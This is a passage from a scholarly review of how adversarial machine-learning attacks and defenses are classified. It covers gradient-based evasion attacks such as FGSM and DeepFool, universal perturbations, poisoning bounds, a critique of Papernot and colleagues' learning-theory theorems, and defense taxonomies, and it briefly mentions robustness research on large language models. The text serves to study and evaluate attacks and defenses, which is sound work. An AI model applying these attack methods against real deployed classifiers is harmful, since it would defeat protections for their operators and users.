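Transferability allows the same attack to be labelled both white-box and black-box. Any white-box method becomes a black-box attack when the attacker runs it on a surrogate and the result carries over to the target, as Biggio and others had shown in 2013. Papernot and colleagues suggest in the SoK that models of similar accuracy on the same task draw similar boundaries between classes, and that each model makes errors in so many directions that two models' errors are likely to overlap. The term "white-box" therefore describes an attacker's knowledge of a particular model better than it describes an algorithm.

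The distinction between white-box and black-box attacks still matters because transfer is unreliable. Liu's group found that images aimed at a chosen wrong class transfer much less often than images meant to cause any error, which is why they used several networks at once. Hiding a model therefore protects better against a burglar who must be recognized as the administrator than against one who can be recognized as anybody. Transfer also depends on how similar the models are. Yuan and colleagues rank it from easy to hard: between copies of one architecture trained on different data, between architectures, and between tasks. They knew of no solution for the hardest case, such as transfer from object detection to segmentation, which labels every pixel. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), however, lists transfer between those two tasks as an established kind.

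### The labels since 2025

Researchers still define these labels differently. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's architecture and parameters. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on tabular data, adds the distribution of the training data, and *Divided We Fall* (2025) adds full knowledge of the data. An attacker who downloads a model whose training data is secret meets only the first definition. *Divided We Fall* also calls white-box access unachievable in the real world, which is hard to reconcile with the many models anyone can download. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey for practitioners that keeps the division into white-box and black-box attacks, warns that open-source models are especially exposed to white-box attacks.

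"Gray-box" is the vaguest label because it covers everything between white-box and black-box. *Baiting AI* (2026), on attacks against industrial control systems, therefore lists what its gray-box attacker has. The attacker knows the families of detectors in use but not their weights or thresholds, has recordings from a related process, and receives at most one noisy alarm signal per second. The paper's black-box attacker receives no alarm signal, and so has less information than the attacker in the MetaMind experiment, who saw a label for every query.

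Other authors divide the black-box category or add to the labels. *FRAME* separates attacks that query the target from those that rely on transfer, and attacks that use the model's scores from those that use only its decisions. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps three labels but states the attacker's query budget, computing power and time separately. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey about robots, adds a "system-level adversary" who may have access to network links, passwords or the messages between machines. This category concerns access more than knowledge, since an attacker with a robot's password may know nothing about its neural network.

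*SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) revises the classification most thoroughly. It records separately how much the attacker knows about the model, how detailed the model's answers are, how many queries the attacker can make, and how far the attacker's data overlap with the training data. In the substitute attack, the attacker has black-box access, sees only labels, can make a limited number of queries, and has no data that overlap with the training data. Any one of these conditions can change without changing the others.

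Duddu and colleagues also treat knowledge as something attackers can gain or pass on. In one experiment, an attacker tried to infer whether men made up 47.5% or 52.5% of the faces in a model's training data. The attacker was right 55% of the time, little better than chance, when using stand-in models trained without querying the target. When a second attacker, also with black-box access, copied the target and shared the copies, accuracy rose to 96.5%, or 98.5% if the copies had the target's architecture.

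## Perturbation size, algorithm and benchmark as new categories

The attack's stage and the attacker's goal and knowledge were already familiar categories from the security research of 2006–2014. The two surveys of deep learning added categories for how an attack algorithm works, how large a change it makes, and which images and networks researchers tested it on. Yuan and colleagues made these axes of their classification, while Akhtar and Mian arranged much of their survey by algorithm name.

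### Five new axes

Yuan and colleagues' attack frequency axis classifies attacks by the number of steps used to compute the change to the input, not by how often attacks occur. A one-time attack computes the change in a single step, while an iterative attack takes many steps and recalculates the direction after each one. Iterative attacks usually produce better adversarial examples, but they need more computing time and more queries to the model. An attacker targeting a program that plays a video game, for instance, may have to alter many frames in a row and have time for only one step per frame.

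Perturbation scope separates individual perturbations, made for one input, from universal ones, which work on a whole dataset. An attacker can prepare a universal perturbation once and reuse it.

Perturbation limitation describes how the attack algorithm treats the size of a perturbation. The algorithm is designed to make an "optimized" perturbation as small as possible, while a "constraint" perturbation only has to stay within a set limit.

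Perturbation measurement is the rule for size, usually an ℓp norm. If the attacker changes pixel i by ηᵢ, the norm is

‖η‖p = (Σ |ηᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this adds up the changes, and with p = 2 it gives ordinary straight-line distance. Two special cases have simpler definitions: ℓ0 counts the changed pixels, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. The choice of norm matters even for an image of three pixels:

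| Change to the three pixels | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0) | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (3, 0, −4) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 3 | 9 | 5.2 | 3 |

Of the changes (6, 0, 0), (3, 0, −4) and (3, 3, 3), the first is the smallest under ℓ0 and ℓ1, the second under ℓ2, and the third under ℓ∞.

These norms are a poor guide to what people notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that shifting a whole image by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it is a large change in any ℓp norm. Yuan and colleagues list one alternative, a "psychometric" similarity score designed to allow small shifts and rotations. It aligns the altered image with the original, then compares brightness, contrast and structure. Only one of the 18 papers in their table of attack methods uses it.

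In the benchmark entries, 10 of the 18 papers used the MNIST digits, 14 used ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, and 12 attacked GoogLeNet, a well-known image-recognition network. Yuan and colleagues consider ImageNet the best test because MNIST and CIFAR-10, another set of small images, have proved easy to attack and to defend. But ImageNet is so large that most researchers use only part of it, so two attacks listed under ImageNet may have been tested on different photographs.

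### Three attacks on a three-pixel classifier

Suppose a classifier computes the score f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − c, where c is a constant. It labels an image "cat" when the score is above zero and "dog" when it is below. A picture of a cat scores 9.

The fast gradient sign method, by Goodfellow and colleagues, changes the picture by

η = ε · sign(∇J)

Here J is the model's loss, and the gradient ∇J shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower it. The method changes every pixel by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. In the example, all three pixels get darker, the score falls by 5ε, and the label changes once ε exceeds 1.8. Goodfellow's group wanted a fast method for making large numbers of adversarial examples for training. But a single step gains little from a larger ε. According to Akhtar and Mian, later tests on ImageNet found error rates of about 63–69%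 for values of ε from 2 to 32.

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, looks for the nearest point at which the label changes. For a linear classifier with weights w, the answer is exact:

η = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

The weights are 1, 2 and 2, so ‖w‖² is 9 and the change is (−1, −2, −2), with an ℓ2 norm of 3. This brings the score to zero, and a tiny extra step crosses the boundary. The fast gradient sign method must change each pixel by 1.8 to reach the boundary, which gives an ℓ2 norm of 3.12. Its change is smaller under ℓ∞, at 1.8 against 2. The boundaries in a deep network are curved, so DeepFool treats them as straight near the current image, takes a step, and repeats until the label changes.

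The same researchers later looked for a universal perturbation, a single η that satisfies two conditions:

‖η‖p ≤ ε, and the label changes for at least a share 1 − δ of images

Their algorithm goes through a set of images and uses DeepFool to find the extra change needed to fool the classifier on each one. It adds these changes to a running total, shrinks the total whenever it exceeds ε, and stops when the total fools the classifier on enough images. Akhtar and Mian report that perturbations with about 4% of the norm of the images fooled leading classifiers roughly 80% of the time or more. About 2,000 training images were enough to find a perturbation that worked half the time.

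Yuan and colleagues classify the three attacks as follows:

| Axis | Fast gradient sign | DeepFool | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | One-time | Iterative | Iterative |
| Scope | Individual | Individual | Universal |
| Limitation | None | Optimized | Optimized |
| Measurement | Element-wise | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| Datasets | MNIST, ImageNet | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | ImageNet |
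| Networks | GoogLeNet | LeNet, CaffeNet, GoogLeNet | VGG, CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet |

All three are white-box and non-targeted and cause false negatives, so they have identical entries on the axes with older counterparts and differ only on the new axes.

### Attacks with a limit, listed as having none

The entry "None" for the fast gradient sign method is hard to defend, because ε limits the change to each pixel. Yuan and colleagues give the same entry to the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, which takes several small steps of the same kind. With a limit of 8, for example, it takes ten steps of size 1, and after each step it moves any pixel that has changed by more than 8 back to the limit. Yuan and colleagues explain that this clipping is meant to avoid large changes, yet they list the method as having no limitation. A third version, which adds a memory of earlier steps,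 appears under "constraint". The universal perturbation appears under "optimized", although its formula contains an explicit limit.

The classification may be based on how the inventors of each attack wrote the problem down. The fast gradient sign method is written as a formula for the perturbation, without a separate constraint that it be smaller than ε. This would not explain the classification of the universal perturbation, which may be due to the use of DeepFool inside its algorithm. Of the four papers under "None", only the one by Nguyen and colleagues clearly belongs there, since their unrecognizable images are not altered photographs. "Element-wise" is a doubtful category too, because a common limit on every pixel is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm, and Akhtar and Mian list the fast gradient sign method under ℓ∞.

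A tester who wants to try a defense against changes of up to 8 per pixel would look under "constraint" and miss two methods that make such changes. The axis combines the separate questions of whether the change has a limit and what the algorithm is designed to achieve. DeepFool is designed to keep the change small and has no preset limit, while the fast gradient sign method is designed to make the error large within a limit.

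### Organizing by named attack

Akhtar and Mian give most of the well-known attacks on image classification their own headings. They group attacks on other tasks by task, with headings for generative models, networks that process sequences, game-playing agents, and object detection.

Their arrangement makes it easy to see how one algorithm grew out of another. Szegedy and colleagues used a slow search, Goodfellow's group replaced it with a single step, and Kurakin's group repeated that step. But a name can cover several attacks. There are three "Carlini and Wagner attacks", one each for the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. One row of the summary table combines the basic iterative method with a variant that pushes the image toward the class the network considers least likely, and it lists both as "non targeted", which is wrong for the variant.

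Apart from the rating for strength, the columns of this table have close equivalents in the other survey. They cover the attacker's knowledge, whether the attack is targeted, whether it works on one image or many, the norm, and "learning", which means one step or several. The two surveys can therefore be checked against each other, and they disagree about some of the best-known attacks:

| Attack | Akhtar and Mian | Yuan and colleagues |
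|---|---|---|
| Search by Szegedy and colleagues | One shot, ℓ∞ | Iterative, ℓ2 |
| Fast gradient sign method | Targeted | Non-targeted |

Akhtar and Mian contradict their own text on the norm, since the text gives a formula that minimizes ℓ2. The original fast gradient sign method moves away from the true label without aiming at another, so "non-targeted" is right, although a later version aims at a chosen label. Even categories that sound purely technical need a rule about which version of an algorithm an entry describes.

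In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) kept the named attacks as a "first generation" and grouped newer work by approach. They also called the fast gradient sign method norm-bounded. They remarked that DeepFool's inventors meant it to measure a model's robustness, but that people now generally treat it as an attack.

### Should an attacker make the smallest possible change?

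Biggio and Roli object to minimally perturbed examples because of this confusion between measurement and attack. They trace the idea to Szegedy and colleagues, who searched for the smallest change because they wanted to find out what deep networks had learned, and expected the background or the object's shape to change. Someone trying to get malware past a detector has no reason to stop altering it as soon as the label flips.

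Their evasion formula describes a maximum-confidence attack, which makes the classifier as confident in the wrong class as the limit on the change allows. In the three-pixel example, a minimum-distance attack stops when the score reaches zero. If the limit is 6 in the ℓ2 norm, a maximum-confidence attack changes the pixels by (−2, −4, −4) and lowers the score to −9, so the classifier labels the image a dog with the same confidence it originally had in the label cat.

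The distance past the boundary matters because a second model with a slightly different boundary may still correctly classify an image that has barely crossed the first model's. Biggio and Roli also cite Carlini and Wagner, who used high-confidence examples to break several defenses proposed against minimally perturbed ones. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for how far the wrong class's score must exceed the others. At zero the attack stops just past the boundary, and at higher values it goes further, so one algorithm can produce both kinds of example. Neither deep-learning survey includes this setting in its table.

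The word "misconception" overstates the disagreement. Maximum-confidence attacks also limit how much the input can change, and the fast gradient sign method already used its whole allowance to increase the error.

### Security evaluation curves

Biggio and Roli recommend testing a classifier with a security evaluation curve, which plots accuracy against the strength of the attack. For evasion, strength is the size of the allowed change. For poisoning, it can be the number of samples the attacker adds to the training data. They give an example of two hypothetical classifiers, one of which is more accurate on clean data but loses accuracy faster under attack. A designer who checked only clean accuracy would choose that one, even though it might perform worse when attacked.

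They argue that such a curve shows how far accuracy can fall for any change up to a given size, while minimally perturbed examples give information only about an average. The second claim is too strong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* explains that minimum-distance attacks produce the whole curve with little computation. Suppose the smallest successful changes for five images have sizes 1, 2, 2, 4 and 9. An attacker with an allowance of 2 fools three of the five, so accuracy is 40%. With an allowance of 4 it is 20%, and with 9 it is zero. An attack with a fixed allowance needs a separate run for each point on the curve, or a search for the smallest allowance that works on each image.

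The criticism does apply to reporting only the average, which here is 3.6 and hides that most of the errors occur at smaller perturbations. *DeepFool* defined robustness as an average of this kind, relative to the norm of the image. Later work has moved toward curves of accuracy against perturbation size. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adopted them because accuracy at a few chosen limits may not reflect a model's full behavior, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) computes them with minimum-norm attacks.

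A curve also guarantees nothing if the attack used to produce it is weak. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an algorithm that misses the worst perturbation makes the model look more robust than it is. They count 18 proposed defenses that three later papers showed to be weaker than first reported.

### The iCub experiment

Biggio and Roli illustrate their argument with an experiment on the iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognize objects from a human teacher. They had run it with Melis, Demontis and colleagues for *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017). A deep network already trained on ImageNet turns the robot's camera image into 4,096 numbers called deep features. A simpler classifier, which the robot can retrain quickly, then uses these to name the object. The dataset has 28 objects, four each of seven kinds, such as cups and plates.

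Melis and colleagues tested three support vector machine classifiers. The first had straight boundaries between classes, and the other two had curved ones. The third also left inputs unlabeled if they were too far from its training examples. The group ran maximum-confidence attacks on each classifier, steadily raising the ℓ2 limit. Some tests aimed for a chosen wrong class and others for any wrong class.

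The two ordinary classifiers lost accuracy at a similar rate. The one that could refuse to label an image stayed accurate under larger changes in most tests, and a stricter threshold helped further but caused more mistakes on unaltered images. With a large enough change, however, the altered images had deep features indistinguishable from those of real objects in the wrong class. No classifier using those features could separate the two, so the deep network itself needed retraining. A minimum-distance attack could easily have failed to reveal this, because it stops once the label changes, when the features may still be far from those of any real example.

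In one series of pictures, the classifier labeled a bottle of laundry detergent a "cup", though the changes to the images were barely visible even at ℓ2 norms above 150 to 200. Each image consists of 49,152 numbers between 0 and 255, so a change with a norm of 200, spread evenly, alters each number by less than 1.

At the smallest changes, the accuracy of the classifier with the refusal option went up. Melis and colleagues suggest that even slight changes moved images into regions far from the training data, where the classifier rejected them. But an attacker who is allowed a large change can also make a smaller one, so accuracy against the best possible attack should never rise as the allowed change grows. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a more powerful attacker seems to do less damage, and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. The rise suggests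 that the attack did not fully account for the option to refuse, and that the defense was somewhat weaker than the curve implies.

### The case for small perturbations

The iCub study also shows why researchers keep perturbations small. Melis and colleagues changed each training image twice, once at random and once with the attack, each time by an ℓ2 norm of 10. The random changes moved the deep features by 0.022 on average and the adversarial ones by 2.386, over a hundred times as far. Since the changes were the same size, the difference must come from their direction, and the comparison isolates an instability in the network. Biggio and Roli accept this use of small perturbations but object to using minimal ones as a full test of security.

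A limit on perturbation size also makes the correct label clear, because nobody disputes that a slightly changed picture of a cat still shows a cat. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the cat with a dog, and "dog" would be the correct label.

With a common norm, limit and dataset, researchers can also compare defenses by a single number or curve. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls this test a "toy game", useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but irrelevant to most practical purposes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends raising the limit until the attack succeeds every time, which helps to expose faulty tests. If a defense still seems to work when the attacker can replace the whole image, the attack is probably faulty.

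### Attackers or experiments?

A norm is only useful for describing an attacker if it matches a limit that the attacker really faces. Gilmer and colleagues examined this assumption in well over fifty papers on defenses. Nearly all of them supposed that the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it within a norm limit. Gilmer and colleagues proposed asking instead what the attacker is free to submit:

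| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can detect | No convincing case found |
| A given input, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks or sounds unsuspicious | An innocent-sounding advertisement that gives commands to a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries certain content | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
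| Anything at all | An object held up to a stolen phone to unlock it |

Viewers of a pirated match do not mind obvious cropping, so the size of the change hardly matters. Road signs are a common example in this literature, but Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attacker could simply knock the stop sign over.

By this standard, the benchmark axis describes only the experiment, since real attackers do not choose a test dataset such as MNIST. The limitation axis mostly describes how a researcher poses the problem. Measurement describes an attacker only where the norm stands for a real restriction, as when a spammer can change only a few words before the message stops making sense. Scope and frequency come closer to describing attackers. An attacker with a universal perturbation can apply it to new inputs without further computation. Yuan and colleagues also report findings that single-step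 perturbations transfer between models more easily than iterative ones and are more likely to still work after being photographed, which would matter to an attacker whose input reaches the model through a camera.

Classifying experiments by perturbation size, algorithm and benchmark is reasonable, and it gives researchers the details they need to choose an algorithm. But a perturbation limit of 8 per pixel is an experimental setting, and readers would be wrong to treat it as a fact about real attackers.

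Two position papers from 2025 review what the norm-based definitions achieved and compare them with research on large language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that resistance to small perturbations was necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and that it allowed quantitative comparisons. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, call the old constraints "tractable but incomplete". They add that many early claims of robustness were still too optimistic because researchers tested their defenses badly. A precise definition made such mistakes easier to find.

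"Necessary" may also be too strong for some systems. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny perturbations if it does worse on ordinary signs. Rando and colleagues concede that even the simplified problem of resisting tiny perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They still recommend such problems for scientific work, because attacks on language models usually have no comparable limit, and any prompt that draws out a harmful answer counts. Researchers could set a limit, for example by allowing an attacker to add only a prefix of fixed length, but Rando and colleagues note that the field has largely avoided such restrictions.

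## The attempt to ground the categories in learning theory

The categories compared so far sort attacks without explaining why the attacks work. In the 2016 preprint of the SoK, Papernot and colleagues looked for an explanation in learning theory. They hoped to find principles that hold for all supervised learning, and arrived at two theorems about what a learner loses when it is attacked.

### Probably approximately correct learning

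The "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model assumes that a fixed but unknown probability distribution, D, produces all the examples, each an input with its correct label. The learner has to pick one classifier from a given family, called the hypothesis class, such as all linear classifiers that use a certain list of words. A classifier's loss is its average error on new examples from D. The learner cannot see D, so it looks for the classifier with the smallest error on the training data. The theory then guarantees that

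P(|r(ĥ) − r(h\*)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where r is the loss, ĥ the learned classifier and h\* the best one in the class. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. If ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.01, then at least 99 times in 100 the learned classifier comes within two percentage points of the best. This requires enough training data and an algorithm that comes close to minimizing the training error.

The guarantee applies only if the model's inputs in use come from the same distribution, D, as its training data, and it covers only average performance. As Papernot and colleagues point out, a classifier can be 100% accurate on data from D and still be wrong about many inputs that D never produces, and an attacker can supply those inputs.

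### A mismatch between two distributions

The preprint's central idea is that poisoning and evasion both create a mismatch between a model's training data and its test data. A poisoner changes the training distribution, for example by putting the same keyword in many training spam messages and later sending spam without it. An evader changes the test distribution, for example by adding cheerful words to spam.

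Comparing the training and test distributions gives a reason to separate training attacks from inference attacks, since the former change the training distribution and the latter change the test distribution. It also explains why collecting more data of the usual kind may not help. But it does not separate attacks from accidents, because fog on a camera lens also changes the test distribution.

Other attacks in the SoK do not fit. Tampering with the learning algorithm may leave both distributions unchanged but break the guarantee's other condition, that the algorithm nearly minimizes the training error. Membership inference changes neither the data nor the model. Learning theory applies differently to model theft, because the thief is a learner whose examples are the target's answers. Papernot and colleagues cite a result that a thief who knows the class of model needs about as many queries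 as there were training examples.

### The Kearns–Li bound

For poisoning, the preprint could draw on a theorem that Kearns and Li published in 1993. If an attacker controls a fraction β of the training data, a learner can guarantee an error rate of ε only if

β ≤ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 10%, ε is 0.1 and the attacker's share can be at most 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. Papernot and colleagues round this to "less than 10%".

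A small example shows where the number comes from. Suppose a filter's owner receives 1,000 honestly labeled messages, of which 100 are bank notices labeled ham. An attacker adds 100 similar notices labeled spam, which is 9.1% of the new total. The filter now has 100 notices with each label. It would have the same data if bank notices were really spam and the attacker had labeled 100 of them ham. No algorithm can tell these two situations apart, and one that picks the wrong label will misclassify all bank notices, which make up a tenth of future mail.

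Random errors do much less damage than deliberate ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy when labels flip at random, as long as the flip rate stays clearly below one half. This fits the experiment in which Biggio and colleagues had to flip about 40% of labels at random to degrade a classifier.

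The bound limits what the best possible algorithm can guarantee, and a particular algorithm may do far worse. Nelson and colleagues added dictionary emails amounting to about 1% of a spam filter's training set. The bound would have allowed an error rate of about 1%, but the filter became useless to most people.

### A game between defender and attacker

Evasion has no equally simple measure of strength, because the attacker may alter any input in many ways. Papernot and colleagues therefore described it as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. They generalized a game by Hardt and colleagues. The defender publishes a classifier h, and the attacker then chooses a rule Δ that turns each input x into an altered input Δ(x):

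- The attacker minimizes the average of a(Δ(x), y) + c(x, Δ(x)), where a is the attacker's own loss from the classifier's answer and c is the cost of making the change.
- The defender minimizes the average of l(Δ(x), y), the classifier's loss on the altered inputs.

Suppose a filter blocks mail that scores 10 or more, each changed word lowers the score by 1, and a spammer finds it worthwhile to change up to three words. Spam that scores 12 will get through as a 9. A defender who expects this can lower the threshold to 7, which stops all spam that originally scored 10 or more but also blocks honest mail that scores 7, 8 or 9.

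Biggio and Roli's poisoning formula reverses the order, so the attacker chooses data first and the learner responds. Both problems have two levels and are hard to solve. The preprint notes that its version is NP-hard in general, which means it is widely believed to have no efficient general solution.

### The first theorem

The theorems leave out the attacker's costs and consider only the distribution that results from the attack. Papernot and colleagues call an attack α-effective against a hypothesis class if even the best classifier in the class for the attacked data has a loss α higher than the best classifier for ordinary data:

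best loss on attacked data = best loss on ordinary data + α

They considered a weaker definition, under which an attack is effective if it raises the loss of the classifier already in use, but rejected it because the defender might recover by collecting different data or by training on the attacked inputs. Under their definition, no amount of data will help unless the defender also changes the hypothesis class. They left open when such attacks exist and what resources they would require. To support their assumption that these attacks are common, they used a drawing of a linear classifier that works well overall and an attacker who sends only inputs from a corner where the true boundary is very crooked.

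Let L be the best loss on ordinary data, and let q be the probability that an attacker is present. Every classifier in the class has a loss of at least L without the attacker and at least L + α with one. Its expected loss is therefore at least

(1 − q)L + q(L + α) = L + qα

This is the first "no free lunch" theorem. If L is 0.05, α is 0.20 and q is 0.3, the expected loss is at least 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.11. Choosing at random among several classifiers does not help, because each has an expected loss of at least 0.11, and so does their average.

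The proof is correct, but most of the result follows from the definition, which already assumes that the attack hurts every classifier in the class. The theorem also does not establish a tradeoff. A single classifier with a loss of 0.05 on ordinary data and 0.25 under attack would meet the bound exactly, without losing any accuracy on ordinary data. A tradeoff arises only when the best classifier for ordinary data differs from the best one for attacked data, and the theorem does not cover that case.

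### The second theorem and its proof

The second theorem is meant to show that a richer class of models helps. A class is "β-rich" relative to a simpler one if it contains the simpler class and can lower the loss by β on any distribution. (This β has nothing to do with the share of poisoned data.) If the attack is α-effective against the simpler class and the defender uses the richer one, the theorem promises a classifier with an expected loss below

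L + qα − β

With the same numbers and a β of 0.03, that would be 0.08.

The printed definition of a rich class cannot be what Papernot and colleagues intended. It requires the richer class's best loss to be no higher than the *smaller* of two numbers: the lowest loss any classifier could achieve, and the simpler class's best loss minus β. Since no loss can go below the lowest achievable one, the simpler class's best loss would have to exceed that minimum by at least β on every distribution. This is impossible if loss means error rate. For any classifier in the simpler class, there is a distribution that always produces the same input, with the label this classifier gives it. The classifier's error on that distribution is zero, so a richer class cannot improve on it. Replacing "smaller" with "larger" makes the definition sensible, because the richer class then has to either improve by β or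 reach the lowest achievable loss. It also explains why the theorem separately assumes that the lowest achievable losses are well below the ones it guarantees.

The proof has a more serious gap. It uses one symbol for two classifiers that may differ, the one in the richer class that is best on *attacked* data and the one that is best on *ordinary* data. The first classifier's loss on attacked data is at most L + α − β, as the proof correctly shows. But the proof also applies the bound L − β to that classifier's loss on ordinary data, and the definition guarantees this bound only for the second classifier.

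Even with the corrected definition, the theorem can fail. Suppose half of all ordinary mail is the note "Are you free tomorrow?" from friends, and half of the mail under attack is the same note from spammers. A filter that sees only the text must give the note a single label. Accepting the note adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the expected loss, and blocking it adds 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. No such filter can have an expected loss below 0.15, although the theorem implies that 0.08 is achievable. The simpler class can still have best losses of 0.05 and 0.25, as in the example, if it contains one filter suited to each situation.

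A weaker result still holds. The definition covers every distribution, including a mixture of 70% ordinary and 30% attacked data. On that mixture, a single classifier from the richer class either beats every classifier in the simpler class by β or does as well as any classifier could. This supports the advice to use richer models but does not establish the theorem's figure, because the simpler class may do much worse on the mixture than L + qα. The theorem does hold as stated if the richer class contains a classifier that classifies every input correctly, since that classifier is best on both distributions.

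Papernot and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. An attacker can cancel the benefit of a richer class by finding an attack that works against it. A richer class also needs more training data, and without enough of it the model may fit chance patterns in the sample and do worse on new inputs.

### "A false one"

Yuan and colleagues summarized the "no free lunch" theorem as "the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness". But the preprint's own chapter on the theorems opens by calling the dichotomy between robustness and better prediction "a false one". Its argument is that adversarial examples are simply errors, since a classifier that labels every possible input correctly cannot be fooled.

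The summary by Yuan and colleagues has a basis in the preprint's introduction, where Papernot and colleagues also describe a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, but add the condition "when learning from limited data". Yuan and colleagues drop this condition. Neither version describes the theorems well, because both theorems assume enough data to find the best classifier in the class. The tension over limited data appears only in the surrounding discussion.

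The argument that the dichotomy is false also depends on defining "accuracy" as accuracy on every possible input. But researchers usually measure accuracy on a test set from the ordinary distribution, and by the preprint's own account a classifier can score perfectly there and still be easy to fool. Where the same input can come with different labels, as with the note from friends and spammers, no classifier can be perfect.

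When Papernot and colleagues cut the theorems from the 2018 version, they also dropped the game, but kept the mismatch account and the Kearns–Li bound. They still wanted a theory, "à la PAC theory", to explain how sensitive learning algorithms are to their data. They wrote that the gap between a model's performance on training and test data was poorly understood for many models, including neural networks. Known bounds on this gap were often too loose to predict how much damage a poisoning attack would do.

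### The tradeoff in recent theory

Later researchers proved that tradeoffs between robustness and accuracy exist in particular settings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a standard example in which many features are each weakly correlated with the correct label. Averaging them gives high accuracy, but an attacker can shift all of them slightly, so a robust classifier must ignore them and make more errors on ordinary inputs. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that one restricted type of model, trained to resist attacks, can lose ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data. According to *Robust Alignment* (2026), such training always lowers accuracy in practice compared with standard training, though some theorists doubt that this is inevitable.

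Accuracy may suffer partly because the hypothesis class is too simple. Nakkiran proposed this explanation, which is close to the idea behind the preprint's second theorem. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), who cite the proposal in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied the opposite extreme, where the learner may draw any boundary between two classes. For attacks of size ε, and under certain conditions on the data, the robust boundary lies within a distance proportional to √ε of the ideal one, or to ε if the ideal boundary is smooth.

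Some tradeoff remains even with flexible boundaries. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) also allowed boundaries of any shape and calculated how much robustness a learner must give up to keep the best ordinary accuracy. In one case with n training examples and attacks of size 1/√n, the extra error under attack can shrink in proportion to n^(−3/8), but only in proportion to n^(−1/3) if the learner must also achieve the best rate on ordinary data. Both errors go to zero, but with a million examples the second is about 1.8 times the first, ignoring constant factors.

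## How the surveys classified defenses

By 2018, researchers had proposed dozens of defenses, including the robust training studied in this theoretical work. All four surveys classified these defenses, but none simply reused its categories for attacks, so a designer who has identified a threat cannot always look up the defense against it.

### Matching defenses to attacks

Papernot and colleagues group defenses by the property a system should have: robustness when training and test data come from different distributions, privacy, or fairness with accountability. Robustness, which has separate parts for training and inference, corresponds to attacks on integrity, and privacy corresponds to attacks on personal data. No group corresponds to model theft or to attacks on availability. Fairness has no matching attack category, although Papernot and colleagues point out that a dishonest data collector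 could make a model discriminate. Accountability can help attackers, because methods that explain a model's decisions also reveal its weaknesses.

This grouping brings out a similarity between privacy and robustness. A private model must not depend much on any one training example, and a robust model must not depend much on small changes to its input. Defenders usually achieve privacy by adding randomness. In randomized response, for example, each user answers a question truthfully with probability q and otherwise answers at random. If q is 1/2 and the question is yes-or-no, someone whose true answer is yes says yes with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no does so with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the privacy level ε is ln 3, about 1.1. The collector can still estimate the share of true answers that are yes. If it is 30%, about 40% of the replies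 will be yes. Subtracting the 25 points due to chance and doubling the rest recovers the 30%.

Biggio and Roli's defense categories follow their attack categories more closely. They divide defenses into reactive and proactive ones, and divide the proactive ones into security by design and security by obscurity. Defenses of the first kind are designed for an attacker with perfect knowledge, while those of the second kind are meant to hinder one who has to probe the system. Within security by design, they treat evasion and poisoning separately. The classification therefore reuses two of their attack axes, knowledge and influence, but not the attacker's goal, and it mentions privacy only in passing.

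They are optimistic about defending against poisoning. They reason that poisoned samples must differ from the rest of the training data to have any effect, so a defender can remove outliers or use a learning method that outliers barely affect. For example, if 99 training points are at 0 and the attacker adds one at 1,000, the average moves to 10 but the median stays at 0. However, poison aimed at a single message can look ordinary, and the Berkeley group's filter test had caught at most a quarter of such emails.

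Yuan and colleagues divide six kinds of defense into "reactive" and "proactive" but don't classify them by any of the axes they use for attacks. As a result, their table of defenses leaves out the distinction between one-step and iterative attacks, even though their taxonomy of attacks includes it and they report that one form of adversarial training helped against one-step attacks but not iterative ones.

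Akhtar and Mian sort defenses into three groups, according to whether the defender changes the training process or the input, changes the network itself, or adds an external model to it. They subdivide the last two groups into complete defenses, which try to label altered images correctly, and defenses that only detect such images. Only one heading, for a defense against universal perturbations, matches a category of attack. The scheme is still practical, because a company that has bought a network and cannot retrain it can turn directly to the defenses that add an external model.

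### Two meanings of "reactive" and "proactive"

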